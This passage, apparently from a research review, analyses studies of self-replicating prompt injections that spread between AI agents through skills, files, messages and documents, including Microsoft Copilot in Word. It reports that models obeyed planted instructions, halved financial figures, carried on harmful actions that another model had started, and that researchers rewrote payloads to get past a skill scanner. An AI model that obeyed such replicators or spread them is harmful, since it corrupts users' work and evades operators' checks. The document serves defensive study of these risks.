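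Hermes scans skills for suspicious commands before installing them, and the scanner blocked the original payloads every time. The researchers had to rewrite the payloads to get them past it, so the 57% success rate applies only to the rewritten versions. A replicator that spreads by exact copying could not make these changes on its own. Hermes also loads the full text of a skill only when a conversation needs it, so the payload did not run automatically at every start.

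On OpenClaw, switching between the four models most susceptible to skills changed the success rate by no more than 4 points. Moving one model from OpenClaw to Hermes lowered it by 34 points. The attack also changed, so the software may not account for the whole drop, but a population of agents running different software could resist a replicator even if they all use the same model. Zhang and colleagues could not compare the web-page carrier because Hermes blocks the private network addresses that hosted their test pages. A page on the public internet would presumably avoid this block.

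Papadopoulos and colleagues saw a similar effect when they moved texts from the coding teams into the chains. Two misaligned texts, promoting AI supremacy and German dominance, had been evolved to spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but in the chain they failed to infect even the first Gemini agent. The main difference between the setups was that the chain agents had OpenClaw's default personality file and the coding agents didn't. The text about whales spread for only a few hops. The other three texts reached ten hops but had little effect on what the agents said when asked about the ideology.

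Agents with an empty personality file caught action payloads more readily than those with the default file. Agents with coding tasks spread these payloads less, mostly because infected agents focused on their projects and didn't mention the replicator. A detailed fictional personality, such as a pirate, did not protect agents from infection.

An agent's settings can keep a self-replicating prompt from persisting even when the model is susceptible. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards its changes when the session ends. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on four models, the sandbox kept the prompt from persisting in any trial. Restricting which commands the agent can run stopped all the payloads, but agents still sent the prompt on in 70% of trials, down from 76%.

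Few operators seem to use the sandbox, the more effective setting. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub, and none turned it on. These files may not be typical, since many were templates or backups.

### Warnings in the system prompt

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a short warning made susceptible agents almost immune. They added a paragraph to the default personality file saying that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that the agent should refuse any request that asks it both to do something and to pass the request on. The action payloads stopped spreading completely. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the replicator from its files.

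The researchers then tried to evolve payloads that could get past the warning on Haiku. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond one hop. Only one reached the first agent with any regularity, and it did so about 5% of the time. They argue that the warning is hard to evade because a replicator needs clear instructions to spread, and agents have been warned to look for such instructions.

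Zhang and colleagues found warnings much less effective. They tested three sets of safety instructions based on what OpenClaw users write. General advice to be careful reduced the replicator's full-cycle success rate from 65% to 55%, and telling agents to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. The strictest set barred agents from changing their own settings because of a message, web page or skill, but the replicator still succeeded in 37% of trials, and in 50% when it arrived as a skill.

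The two studies differed in both the warning and the attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning described self-spreading text, and their replicators were obviously written to spread. Zhang and colleagues' warning did not mention spreading, and their replicator looked like routine configuration. In the trials that they inspected, the agent usually found the warning and the planted text in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed the more specific one. The studies also used different models, and Zhang and colleagues ran only five trials per model for each combination of carrier, payload and warning. Testing Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning against Zhang and colleagues' attack would be informative.

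A warning in the system prompt changes how an agent responds to the same text, somewhat as a model update does. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.6 behaves as if it always had the warning in its system prompt. If so, operators could give some susceptible models much of Sonnet's protection by adding the warning, without waiting for a new version.

### The failed test on social media

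The replicators that spread through direct messages did not spread through social media posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. To complete a cycle, an agent had to read an infected post, save the replicator, restart, and write a new post that infected another agent. The researchers evolved payloads for this setting on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some posts infected the agent that read them, but no replicator infected a second agent, even with a harmless payload.

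Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts on the site distracted them. The agents that did become infected wrote new posts that mixed the replicator with philosophical ideas from the site. These posts kept too little of the original prompt to infect other agents.

The researchers had some success only when they stopped relying on the agent to copy the text. Instead, when an agent ran the attacker's installation script, the script overwrote the agent's personality file with the infected one. Gemini 3 Flash was again the easiest host of the three, with about 60% of attempts completing one transmission. The rate was about 5% on GPT-5.4, and the attack failed on Haiku. The researchers did not test whether the chain continued.

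The failure does not show that replicators cannot spread on social networks, because the test site had few agents and no one posted while an agent was using it. After restarting, agents often recognised the other users' names and may have seen no point in repeating a message to the same audience. Still, Papadopoulos and colleagues believe that spreading on the real site would be even harder.

Their analysis of Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026 fits that view. After removing a large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts and found around 2,000 that tried to spread something like a replicator. In almost every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the related posts. In the most prominent case, seven apparently coordinated bots asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Some agents complied, but activity died down soon after the bots stopped. A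 pseudo-religion with its own installable package lasted slightly longer, perhaps partly because people took an interest in it.

### A separate attack for each model

Zhang and colleagues used the same wording for every model, whereas *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a separate attack template for each of four models. An AI agent developed the templates under human supervision, revising each one until it reached a second assistant in the development simulations. The researchers then tested the templates, without further changes, in 36 new simulated groups of people who shared files, running each group twice.

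| Model | Runs that infected at least one assistant | Runs that reached a second hop | Assistants fully infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 32% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 71% |

The first two columns appear to count assistants that kept the attacker's goal, even if they lost the instructions for spreading it. The last column counts only assistants that kept both. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants kept the goal but only 71% also kept workable instructions, so it was the most easily infected model but not clearly the best host for further spread.

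Many chains were still going when the simulation ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that a chain's chance of continuing from one hop to the next was 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 93% on GPT-OSS-120B, 84% on Kimi-K2.6 and 71% on GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacker's server restored the text at each step, so these figures overstate how well the models could preserve it unaided.

Without the server, the researchers tested only DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attack infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second in 30% and a third in 12%. It reached a second hop in 50% of runs in healthcare operations and 10% in personal productivity, perhaps because healthcare workers exchange more structured documents. Each category of work had only ten runs, so the differences between categories are uncertain. The researchers searched only modestly for a good template, so a better one might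 spread further.

The effort needed to find a working template varied much more between models than the success rates did. The search took between 109 test jobs and 4,002, the latter for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers also began a search on Grok 4.6 but stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about 20% of development runs reached a second hop. Luna's results had been similarly poor at a comparable stage, but its search later found a working template.

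If the researchers had stopped the Luna search as early as the Grok search, they might have reported that both models were nearly resistant. They conclude that stronger models may make an attack harder to find without ruling it out. Two models are weak evidence for that, and a longer Grok search might also have failed. The researchers did not test the strongest assistants available.

Luna seems more resistant than the other three models. It required the longest search, and the resulting template still infected the smallest share of assistants. The true difference may be larger, because each search ended once a template met the same minimum standard. Longer searches on the other models might have produced templates that spread further.

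There is also evidence that self-replicating prompts can arise without anyone setting out to write them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report describing prompt injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. These injections emerged during adversarial training of OpenAI's own models, and the company observed no effects outside simulated tools.

### Resistance or a poor fit

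A low infection rate can mean that a model resists self-replicating prompts in general, or only that the particular prompt tested did not work on it. The three studies hold different things fixed, so they provide different evidence about which explanation is correct.

| Study | Attack text | What a difference between models shows |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentWorm* | Same wording for every model | How models respond to one particular attack |
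| *Mind Viruses* | Evolved on one model and tried on others | How well a text transfers from that model |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Optimised separately for each model | How far a tailored attack gets, and at what cost |

In *AgentWorm*, an attack that was not tailored to Kimi succeeded on Kimi-K2.5 40% of the time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a template made for Kimi-K2.6, and 76% of clean assistants that read an infected file adopted its goal. The two papers differ in model version, carrier and measure of success, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure the effect of tailoring. Still, an attacker who tailored the attack to Kimi-K2.5 could probably do better than 40%.

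GPT-5.4's immunity to the AI supremacy text is similarly weak evidence of resistance, because the researchers evolved that text on Gemini 3 Flash and did not make one for GPT-5.4. Haiku's rejection of misaligned ideologies is stronger evidence because the researchers tried to evolve such texts on Haiku itself and always failed.

Sonnet 4.6 is the best case for real resistance. The researchers searched for a text that would work on it, tried harmless payloads and removed its default personality, but Sonnet still identified the attempt to spread and refused. However, their method produced texts that openly asked to be spread, and they do not rule out that a subtler text would work. The search may also have been too short. A similar search against the warning on Haiku tested a little over 150 texts, while the one for Luna took 4,002 jobs. Texts and jobs are different units, but a search on the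 scale of Haiku's could easily miss an attack that takes one on the scale of Luna's to find.

Some failures happen because the host model lacks ability, not because it resists the prompt or is a poor fit for it. In *AgentWorm*, most failures on Minimax and DeepSeek came from output formatting errors rather than refusals. A more capable version of either model could make fewer of these errors and become a better host, unless its developer also trained it to reject the replicator.

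Attacks tailored to each model can show that many models are potential hosts without showing that any one prompt can replicate on many of them. The table of results in *Share-Borne AI Virus* would look the same whether four prompts each worked on only one model or a single prompt worked on all four. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to run each template on the other three models and check whether the newly infected assistants passed it on.

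## Experiments in which agents run different models

To find out whether a mix of models slows a replicator, researchers have to let agents on different models infect each other. Most replicator studies, including those by Papadopoulos and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, tested one model at a time. The closest experiments involved an infectious image, unfinished work that one model handed to others, and a worm that moved between agent programs. Only the image experiment mixed models within a population.

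### One image among identical agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) showed how an adversarial image can spread through a large simulated population of similar agents. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the system to test a defence. In each round, half the agents act as questioners, and the system randomly pairs each one with an answerer. The questioner picks an image from its album using an encoder, a model that turns text and images into numbers that software can compare. The questioner then sends the image with a question, and the answerer adds the image to its own album.

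The attacker plants one optimised image in one agent's album. The encoder ranks this image above the others, and the vision-language model responds with a harmful sentence the attacker chose. The sentence enters the chat history, which makes the encoder more likely to pick the image again, and the software copies the image exactly.

Let r be the infected share of agents, β the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The share then changes at the rate

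dr/dt = β × r × (1 − r) / 2 − γ × r.

R0 is β / (2γ). The 2 is there because an agent is a questioner in only half of the rounds. If R0 is above 1, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R0 is 4 and the infected share settles at 75%. Agents recover mainly by discarding old images when their albums are full, so agents with smaller albums recover faster.

If every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, one infected agent in a population of one million leads to more than half a million infected agents within 34 rounds. Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured slower growth in populations of 128 agents that all ran the model LLaVA-1.5-7B and the encoder CLIP. Without a defence, four versions of the attack had infected 37% to 69% of agents by round 16, compared with 94% in the equation's fastest case. By round 32, they had infected 94% to 100%. These figures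 are approximate. For two of the four versions, the reported share of agents currently infected at round 16 exceeds the share ever infected, which is impossible.

The equation has a single β because all the agents are alike. Wu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using one model for every agent makes the population more vulnerable, a point they credit to Gu and colleagues.

### A population with two models and two encoders

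In a further test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each agent a model (LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP) and an encoder (CLIP or DINOv2), so senders and receivers often differed. They plotted the course of the outbreak and wrote that the virus "performs worse" in this population, but did not quantify the drop.

The result is in the expected direction, since optimised images rarely transfer between vision-language models. But the models and the encoders varied at once, so the test cannot separate their effects. About a quarter of the agents would have had each of the four combinations of model and encoder.

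*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) attributes the spread in *Agent Smith* to visual encoders that the agents share. An agent whose encoder does not rank the image highly will seldom select it or send it on. An agent with a susceptible encoder but a resistant model could still send the image while answering harmlessly, though probably less often, because its chat history would lack the harmful sentence.

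Wu, Zhang and colleagues counted a questioner as infected only if it picked the image and asked the harmful question, and an answerer only if it gave the harmful answer. They would have missed an agent that passed the image on without producing the harmful text. Some of the drop could therefore reflect less harmful output rather than less spread.

The defence spreads a "cure" image that the encoder ranks above the virus but that produces normal answers, and it worked almost as well in the mixed population. Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain that the cure is easier to optimise because it only has to influence the encoder. This is weak evidence that having to control two different vision-language models was the bigger obstacle for the virus. It is weak because a cure only has to outrank the virus in agents that would otherwise pick the virus, so it may not have needed to work well with both encoders.

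If the infection spread less in a mixed population than in an all-LLaVA one, that would not show that diversity itself helped, because InstructBLIP might be harder to infect or less likely to pass the infection on. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test a uniform population for each combination of model and encoder, a population that mixes only the models, and one that mixes only the encoders.

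The shape of the infection curve would also help show how many combinations the image worked on. If it worked on only one of the four, infections would level off at about a quarter of agents. If it worked on all four but less reliably, the outbreak would grow more slowly and could still reach nearly every agent.

### Unsafe work handed to another model

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues, uses a benchmark called *RogueHandoff-20*, which records more clearly which model sent the work and which received it. The benchmark contains 20 simulated tasks, such as handling a customer refund or releasing software. A modified Qwen3.8-27B model with weakened refusals began each task in a harmful way, and the researchers stopped it just before the harmful action. They then gave this history to another model as if it were that model's own earlier work and told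 it to continue. A protected log recorded whether the second model carried out the action.

Each recipient also received a normal version of the task and a direct request for the same harmful action. The table shows how often each recipient took that action.

| Recipient | Normal task | Direct request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
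| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The first recipient was the same modified Qwen model that had written the harmful work, so only the other three rows show adoption across models, at rates of 40% to 85%. The Qwen row is not a fair measure of how much better an attack works within one model, because this model also complied with 90% of direct requests.

Two more recipients got the pending action as ordinary text because their providers did not accept an unfinished tool call. A second DeepSeek-V4-Flash service did harm in all 20 cases, and a model that a third party sold as GPT-5.5 did so in 10 of 19. Wu, Ying and colleagues could not verify which models these services ran.

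The results show that a model can adopt harmful work that a different model began, even if it usually refuses a direct request for the same action. Models that were better at resisting direct requests were also better at resisting inherited work, but the differences are uncertain because each model ran each task only once. For instance, the gap between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash comes from three tasks.

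The finished action seems to have carried over between models more than the reasoning before it. Wu, Ying and colleagues repeated the test with only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the Qwen model's output. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of these 60 cases, all among the 22 in which the output was cut just after a complete tool call. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm in its 60 cases, but it timed out or left the task unresolved instead of completing it safely.

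If this pattern holds, running different models may do little to protect agents that take over each other's work and pending actions. An ordinary message from another agent might have less influence, because the recipient would not see the requested action as its own.

None of this is self-sustaining spread. The harmful work contained no instruction to copy it, the researchers delivered it, and no recipient passed it to a third agent. Suppose an infected agent hands work to five others before operators clean it, and each recipient adopts the harmful plan 40% of the time. R0 would then exceed 1 only if more than half of the agents that adopted the plan passed it on in an equally effective form. At an adoption rate of 85%, that threshold would fall to about 24%.

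### A worm that crossed between agent programs

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, observed onward transmission, but mainly tested differences in software. They used three open-source agent programs, labelled Frameworks A, B and C to hide their names while the developers fix the weaknesses. The agents communicated through services such as Slack and Telegram. An agent that read the replicator saved it in a file that the program later loaded on a schedule. The agent then posted the text to a shared channel, where another agent could read it.

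The worm infected a chain of three agents within each program. It also infected a chain of three that crossed from one program to another, with no changes for the new program and no human involvement after the first message. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues had to rewrite their payloads to get past the scanner in Hermes Agent. The worm may have spread more easily between Zha and Wang's programs because those programs shared a basic design. In each program, the researchers found 8 to 12 places where the agent could save text that would later return to the model.

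In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash each followed the attack every time, over one hop and over several. Zha and Wang do not report how many trials they ran in this comparison, or which model ran each agent in the cross-program chain. The chain is evidence that a replicator can spread between programs, but all three agents may have run the same model, so it is not evidence of spread between models.

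Zha and Wang conclude that the attack exploits the design of agent programs rather than a weakness of particular models. Their evidence for this is weak because they tested only two models, both small, and both complied every time. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the action payloads, even when they were already in its settings, so a model can still stop a replicator that the software lets in.

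Zha and Wang's replicator may still be better suited to crossing between models than one that depends on exact wording, because they optimised it to survive summaries and paraphrases. They used one language model to propose texts, another to rewrite them as an agent might, and a third to judge what remained. Optimised texts kept more of their instructions to persist and spread than ordinary ones did, although strong compression still removed exact wording. They did not publish how large the improvement was.

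### A mix of models that increased spread

*Contagion Networks* (2026) examines how agents' preferences for particular problem-solving strategies spread to other agents, and its results seem to contradict the idea that diversity is a barrier. When agents came from different model families, the matrix of influences between them had a largest eigenvalue of 1.296 on average over four runs, which is above the threshold for a cascade. Groups of agents running the same model did not produce a cascade.

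These preferences are not replicators, because no text contains an instruction to copy it, and an agent can shift its preference slightly, whereas a replicator either completes its cycle or does not. The networks being compared may also differ in layout, since *Contagion Networks* describes the same-model agents as connected in a chain. If influence runs only one way along a chain, it never returns to an earlier agent to be amplified, whatever models the agents run.

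Still, individual influences were similarly strong in the two settings, and the difference came from how they combined. Testing one pair of models at a time could miss such an effect. The same could happen with replicators if each of two models infected the other more easily than it infected copies of itself. A mixed population would then have a higher R0 than either model alone.

### A test of every sender and receiver

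A decisive experiment would start by measuring transmission for every ordered pair of models, including each model paired with itself (25 pairs for five models). For each pair, the researchers would infect an agent running the first model, let it write its own outgoing copy of the prompt, and give that copy to a clean agent running the second. They would then restart the second agent and check whether it could infect a third. This would identify recipients that follow a payload without becoming infectious, and copies that lose something only when a particular model rewrites them.

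Low transfer rates matter, so each pair needs a fairly large number of trials. Wu, Ying and colleagues point out that no harmful outcomes in 20 trials would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 13.9%. Ruling out a rate above the 4% threshold in the earlier example of five equal families takes 74 trials without a success, at the same confidence level. For 25 pairs, that is 1,850 trials, fewer than the 2,250 in *AgentWorm*. Testing five replicators, each developed on a different model, would take 9,250.

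The second stage would place the same models in whole populations. The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* set in advance which assistant reads or writes each file and when. Researchers could reuse this method, keeping the schedule, the number of contacts, the software and the cleaning rate fixed and changing only which model runs each assistant. They would test each model in a population that runs only that model, then test several mixed populations. In the mixed populations, they would shuffle the models among the assistants so that the same model does not always run the assistant whose files are most widely read.

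Experimenters should record how often clean agents encounter the replicator separately from how often they adopt it. In a mixed population, resistant agents write fewer infected files, so susceptible agents encounter the replicator less often. A low infection rate among susceptible agents could then be mistaken for resistance.

Simulations that end too soon are another problem, since 65 of the 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains in *Share-Borne AI Virus* may have stopped only because time or clean assistants ran out. Let H be the number of hops that a chain reached, and let δ be 1 if the chain died out and 0 if the simulation cut it short. The estimated chance of continuing from one hop to the next is

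sum of (H − 1) / [sum of (H − 1) + sum of δ].

If two chains each reached four hops but only one died out, the estimated chance of continuing at each hop is 6/7, or 86%. Counting both as having died out would give 75%. In a mixed population, this chance may vary along the chain as the replicator reaches different models, so a single average could hide where it usually stops.

A mixed population should be compared with the average of the uniform populations, not with the most susceptible one. If each model has a fixed chance of catching the replicator and a fixed chance of passing it on, whichever model the other agent runs, and contacts are random, then the R0 of an even mixture equals the average R0 of the uniform populations. A lower R0 would show that the replicator spreads less easily between models than within them, and a higher R0 would show that it spreads more easily.

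In the earlier example, a population running only model A or only model B would have an R0 of 1.5, while the even mixture had 1.25. The barrier between the models therefore reduced R0 but was too weak to stop the outbreak. Researchers would also need to compare outbreak sizes, since R0 alone does not determine them.

The result would also depend on how the researchers developed the replicator. Testing only with text optimised on one model would probably make a mixed population look safer than it is against an attacker who knows the mix. The experiment should therefore include texts optimised on the mixed population, with the same search budget as those optimised on single models. If the texts optimised on the mix also failed to spread, that would be much stronger evidence that model diversity was protecting the population.

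## How alike deployed models are and how fast they change

Researchers choose which models the agents run in an experiment, but in deployment the mix depends on which products people buy, which models those products use, and how soon developers replace those models. A specialist prompt can spread only if more than a threshold share of agents run its host model. In the earlier examples, that threshold ranged from 1.2% to 91%.

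### Estimating which models run agents

Few public figures on model use count agents. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers, ranks models by tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Its figures leave out requests that go directly to a developer and models that people run on their own computers. They also give more weight to agents that handle more text. Suppose a model processes 10% of all tokens, and each of its agents uses a third as many tokens as an agent on any other model. The model then runs 25% of agents. That is just above the 24% threshold for a replicator as infectious as Zhang and colleagues' was on Minimax-M2.5, with cleaning after one cycle. Judged by its share of tokens, the model would seem much too rare for the replicator to spread.

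A ranking of models within one agent program, such as OpenClaw, would be closer to a count of agents, but it would cover only people who use that program. In surveys of companies, a company that buys from three developers usually counts once for each, so the shares can add up to more than 100% and don't show whose models run most of its agents. Spending figures give more weight to expensive models. Surveys and spending figures may also record the company that sold the product instead of the one that made the model.

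A replicator's spread also depends on how many of a developer's models it works on, so even an accurate share of agents for each developer would not be enough to estimate it. If a developer's models run 40% of agents, divided equally among four models, each model runs 10%. With five contacts per cycle, an infection chance of 84% and cleaning after one cycle, a replicator has an R0 of 0.42 if it works on one of the four models and 1.68 if it works on all of them. In the competition replays, models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, so the share of agents a replicator can infect is probably between the single model's share and the developer's.

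An organisation that controls all its agents can count how many run each model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, considers organisations of this kind. Different departments often automate their work separately and connect their agents later, so an agent that processes new employees might come to exchange messages with agents that manage computer accounts and payroll. All three may run the same model if the organisation has only one approved supplier, but they could run an unplanned mix if each department chose its own. For a replicator that gets inside, each model's share within the organisation matters more than its global share, because the organisation's agents mostly contact each other.

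OpenAI reported that the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran on several OpenAI models, mainly one internal research model. The incident doesn't measure host range, because the evaluation ran only OpenAI's models and a replicator had no others to spread to.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Reid and colleagues list six ways in which groups of agents can fail. One is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. An organisation could have this problem even if its agents all run different models, as long as those models are similar.

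The largest study of such similarity, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. It left out correct answers because two accurate models will agree on most of those however different they are.

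On a question with k options, two models that choose among the wrong ones at random agree with probability

1 / (k − 1).

Every HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option 33% of the time by chance. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and chance agreement there averages 13%. Actual agreement averaged 60% on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face, or 0.40 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for complete agreement. All model pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than chance.

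Chance is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two students who had never met would tend to pick the same ones. Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative because every pair faced the same questions. The table shows Kim and colleagues' estimates of how agreement varied with the models' characteristics, as the difference in percentage points from a pair of average accuracy with different developers and designs.

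| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Hugging Face, where all the models are open, shared origins affected agreement more than accuracy did. On HELM, which includes many commercial models, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer. The HELM estimates imply 74% agreement between two models from different developers that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 54% between two models from the same developer that are both one standard deviation below average. Choosing the best model from each of several developers may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

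In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with their own for 450 of the pairings. Any two models tended to deviate from the human ratings in the same direction, again more so if both models were accurate. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because an unusual human rating shifts both models' deviations in the same direction.

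Some models are much more alike than you would expect from their names. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both got the same roughly 3,000 questions wrong on the HELM test, about 22% of the total, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but coincidence can't plausibly explain this much agreement. They may share an underlying model, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers twice. By the same measure, two Llama models, one of which Meta built on an earlier text-only model, agreed on 97%.

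None of these tests measured whether models obey the same planted instructions. Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments suggest that similarity matters, because attacks transferred better after one model had learned from another's harmless answers. But accurate models can differ greatly in how they respond to prompt injections, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did in the competition replays. Developers can train models to distrust instructions in data even as the models' factual mistakes become more alike. Correlated errors are therefore better evidence that models interpret a text the same way than that they will all follow its instructions.

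### Why counting brands overstates diversity

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which shows how much variety different models provide. Each firm used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

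Some firms will have chosen the same model, so if they drew from all 20 models in the study, they would have used about 13 different ones on average. Thirteen independent rankings would exclude only about 2% of applicants. Five or six independent rankings, less than half that number, would produce the 20% exclusion rate.

Nobody seems to have made the same calculation for replicators, but a simple example with five equally common brands of agent shows how a miscount could mislead. A replicator infects 84% of the agents it meets from one brand and none from the others. If each infected agent contacts five agents per cycle and is cleaned after one cycle, R0 is 0.84 and the replicator dies out. If a second brand secretly runs the same model, R0 is 1.68. If the second brand instead runs a fine-tuned descendant on which the replicator works half as well, R0 is 1.26. The replicator spreads in both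 cases, although someone who treated the five brands as unrelated models would expect it to die out.

Products with different brand names may use the same model or related ones. A company may build its product on another company's model, as Microsoft does with Copilot. It may also fine-tune an open model and rename it, or train its own model on a rival's outputs. Wu, Ying and colleagues could not confirm that a model a reseller called GPT-5.5 was actually GPT-5.5. Counting brands can therefore overestimate the number of distinct models, but it can also underestimate it, because one product may send different requests to different models.

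Shared mistakes can weaken defences too. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. The effect was especially strong for models from the same developer. A model that screens messages for replicators could similarly miss the ones that the agent's own model accepts. Suppose the agent's model accepts 40% of replicators and the screening model misses 40%. If the two fail independently, 16% of replicators get through and infect the agent, but if they fail on the same texts, 40% do. An operator might therefore gain more from a screening model whose weaknesses differ from the agent's than from one with a slightly lower miss rate.

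### Old versions that stay in use

A developer that hosts a model can change the version behind a product without users doing anything. Companies that build their own agents often prefer to pin a particular version, because a new one may respond differently to prompts they have already tested. A pinned version stays in use until the company switches or the developer retires it.

A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model but cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, and anyone who downloaded it can keep running it indefinitely. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the template made for that model fully infected more than twice as large a share of assistants as the template made for GPT-5.6 Luna. The two are separate models, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of an update, but it shows that an older open model can still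 be easy to infect after its developer has released newer ones.

The agents that nobody updates can be enough to sustain an outbreak. Take a population in which every agent runs the same version, an infected agent has five new contacts per cycle, and 84% of contacts lead to infection. Let u be the share of agents that move to a new version, and p the chance of infecting one of those agents. For a fixed text,

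R0 = (5 / γ) × [0.84 × (1 − u) + p × u].

If operators clean infected agents after one cycle and the new version is completely immune, they have to update more than 76% of agents to stop the spread. If the replicator still infects the new version in 10% of contacts, they have to update more than 86%. If operators clean only 5% of infections each cycle, they have to update almost 99% of agents to an immune version, and a version that is still infected in 10% of contacts would not stop the outbreak even if every agent were updated.

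If unmaintained agents mostly contact each other, these figures are too optimistic. A company that pinned all its assistants to one version years ago could have its own outbreak after nearly everyone else had switched.

### One update for every user

A central update can reach millions of users before a replicator has gone through many cycles, but it can also make them all more vulnerable at once. Suppose a product's current model becomes infected in 15% of contacts and its replacement in 25%. With five contacts per cycle and fast cleaning, the update raises R0 from 0.75 to 1.25 for the whole user base.

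This could happen even if the new model were better by all the usual measures, because a more capable model may copy a replicator more reliably, as GPT-4o did in Lee and Tiwari's experiments.

Releasing an update in stages would let the developer notice a rise in infections among the first users before everyone else got the new version. It would also keep the remaining users on the old version for longer, which is harmful if the replicator is already spreading there. Whether to stage the release depends on which version the replicator spreads through more easily, and the developer may not know that without testing replication directly.

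### Two fixes for Copilot in Word

Microsoft 365 Copilot can draft a Word document from a user's other files. In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), Håkon Måløy describes a file with hidden instructions that Copilot follows and copies into the document it is writing. In his demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) adds that when Måløy used only the infected report as a source for the next quarter's report, Copilot halved those figures too and copied the instructions again. He showed a prompt spreading from one document to the next in a widely sold product, whereas most earlier tests of self-replicating prompts used simulations or open-source agents.

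Microsoft changed the product twice while Måløy waited to publish.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft introduced a new editing feature as the first fix |
| 9 April | Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, but that a version with a different task did |
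| 14 July | Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 as the second fix |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduced the whole chain on GPT-5.6, by then the latest model |
| 28 July | Måløy published, 144 days after his first report, with the type of attack still working |

Måløy's tests support his conclusion that neither fix closed the vulnerability. They don't show that a single replicator survived both fixes, because he changed the instructions each time. The first fix stopped the original wording, so it might well have ended an outbreak of unaltered copies, but the product was still vulnerable to anyone who wrote a new version.

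En Klype Salt also gives no success rates. A single working demonstration would look the same even if the move to GPT-5.5 had cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, but that drop would greatly affect spread. The reproduction number of an infected document is the average number of later drafts that use it as a source, multiplied by the chance that Copilot copies the instructions into each. To sustain the spread, the document must be a source for just over one later draft on average at a 90% success rate, and for more than three at 30%.

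Whether a fix arrives in time depends on how quickly people reuse documents. The second fix came 96 days after Måløy found the new version of his attack. If staff used each infected report only for the next quarter's report, as in the demonstration, the replicator would go through about one generation in that time. If they reused infected documents every week, it would go through 13 generations. Starting from one document, an R0 of 1.25 would produce about 18 new infected documents in the thirteenth generation, and an R0 of 2 would produce about 8,000.

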